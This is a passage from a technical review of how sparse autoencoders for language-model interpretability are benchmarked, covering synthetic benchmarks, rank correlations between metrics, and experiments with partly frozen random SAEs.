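Researchers can also use synthetic data to test the benchmarks they apply to language models. In the audit described earlier, Chanin built synthetic versions of three benchmarks and checked whether 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench ranked in the same order on each benchmark as on MCC and F1.

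The three are sparse probing, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). SCR deletes latents linked to a misleading cue. TPP deletes the latents that matter most for recognising one class, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms recognition of that class more than recognition of other classes.

| Benchmark | Latents used or deleted | Rank correlation with MCC | Rank correlation with F1 |
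|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP | 10 (standard) | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 (standard) | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing tracks MCC reasonably well, but it can't distinguish good SAEs from better ones. With 16 latents, almost all trained SAEs had an accuracy above 0.99 on single features, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

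At the standard setting, TPP scores are unrelated to MCC, and SAEs with better F1 tended to have worse TPP scores. At SCR's standard setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the oracle, a perfect dictionary, though the metric looks acceptable if the oracle is left out. This may be because a perfect dictionary keeps the misleading cue in one or two latents, so deleting ten removes at least eight others. Chanin didn't test this explanation.

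This reasoning is partly circular, because one reason to trust SynthSAEBench is that its rankings resemble those of language-model benchmarks, and the audit uses SynthSAEBench to decide which of those benchmarks to trust. If TPP and SCR are unreliable, agreement with any overall ranking that includes them is weaker evidence for trusting the synthetic data.

Other parts of the audit avoid this problem because they use only language models. On Gemma-2-2B, TPP and SCR scores with 500 deleted latents got worse as the SAEs trained, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. Chanin also trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs three times each. On several benchmarks, including SCR at its standard setting, a different SAE scored highest in each of the three rounds.

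Language-model benchmarks may therefore be too noisy to confirm a small improvement found on synthetic data, so a tester who sees no improvement on a language model has to check whether the benchmark could have detected one. Chanin's most reliable benchmark, a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5, can distinguish two SAEs from one evaluation of each if their scores differ by about 0.008. SCR at its standard setting requires a difference of about 0.031.

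### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested the benchmarks another way, by training SAEs on language models with some of the SAEs' weights held at or near random values. If a benchmark measures whether an SAE has learned the right features, these SAEs should score much worse on it than ordinary ones.

The best of them scored 0.87 on interpretability (how well descriptions of latents predict when the latents fire), close to the 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The table gives other results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. Its "causal editing" figures are RAVEL scores.

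| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single frozen version matches the trained SAE on everything. The SAE with the frozen decoder does well on sparse probing but badly on editing. RAVEL scores editing by averaging how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, and the frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely better. Makelov and colleagues also found that freezing the decoder made editing significantly worse.

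The good sparse probing score is less surprising, because sparse probing and interpretability scores depend only on when latents fire. The encoder determines when they fire, and it was trained, so a latent can learn to fire on a real property even if its decoder vector is random. Chanin's SAE with a shuffled decoder kept its scores on these benchmarks for the same reason.

The version that does well on editing is also less random than it sounds. Its decoder vectors had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions, so training could turn each one by up to 37 degrees. That is enough for a vector to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction. Without training, the best of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.1 with a given feature.

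Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such an SAE has practically no chance of reaching an arbitrary feature's exact direction, but the SAE can learn a rough approximation. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which limits the approximation to a cosine of about 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the sparse probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64.

The trained SAEs also beat the frozen versions more often than the headline figures suggest. Across two models and three layers, they were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

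That criticism holds, because a score of 0.90 on interpretability is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features if a partly random SAE can score 0.87. They recommend training the frozen versions alongside any new type of SAE and reporting the gap on each benchmark. Running the frozen versions on SynthSAEBench too would show how low MCC can fall before the benchmark scores drop.

### Objections to the testbeds

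**Nonlinear features.** Some tests plant circles and other shapes instead of single directions, but these features still lie in a small subspace. None of the tests measures how an SAE handles a feature with no fixed direction or subspace.

Real networks may have structure that the synthetic data lacks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest building synthetic data under several theories of how networks represent features, then comparing how SAEs train on each with how they train on a language model. A poor match would be evidence against a theory, but a good match would be weaker evidence for it, because different structures can produce the same training curves.

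The artificial English grammar had a vocabulary of only 60 words, and Othello-GPT has a vocabulary of only 60 moves. A dictionary with hundreds or thousands of latents can assign one to every token and still have many left over, so it may represent a general property with separate latents for individual cases. A language model handles far more words, phrases and contexts than an SAE has latents, so results on rare features are especially unlikely to carry over.

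Makelov and colleagues worked with sentences that follow a few templates. An SAE trained only on such sentences doesn't have to divide its latents among thousands of other topics. SAEs trained on general text did worse, which suggests that this matters a great deal. Finding suitable attributes for each new task also takes a lot of work, which limits how many tasks researchers can check.

People chose the features used as ground truth, so the doubt about whether Othello-GPT's units are board squares also applies to names in GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues reduce this doubt by choosing attributes that earlier work had shown to affect GPT-2's predictions. They also tried a more flexible set of attributes, and its directions approximated the ones they already had, but other descriptions could still fit equally well.

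A benchmark can be useful even when its concepts aren't the model's own features. For example, Chanin says a model might represent "this is the letter L" as two features, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter. When he tested sparse probing with 16 latents on combinations of two or three common planted features, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with MCC, higher than for single features. But real concepts may combine features in much more complicated ways.
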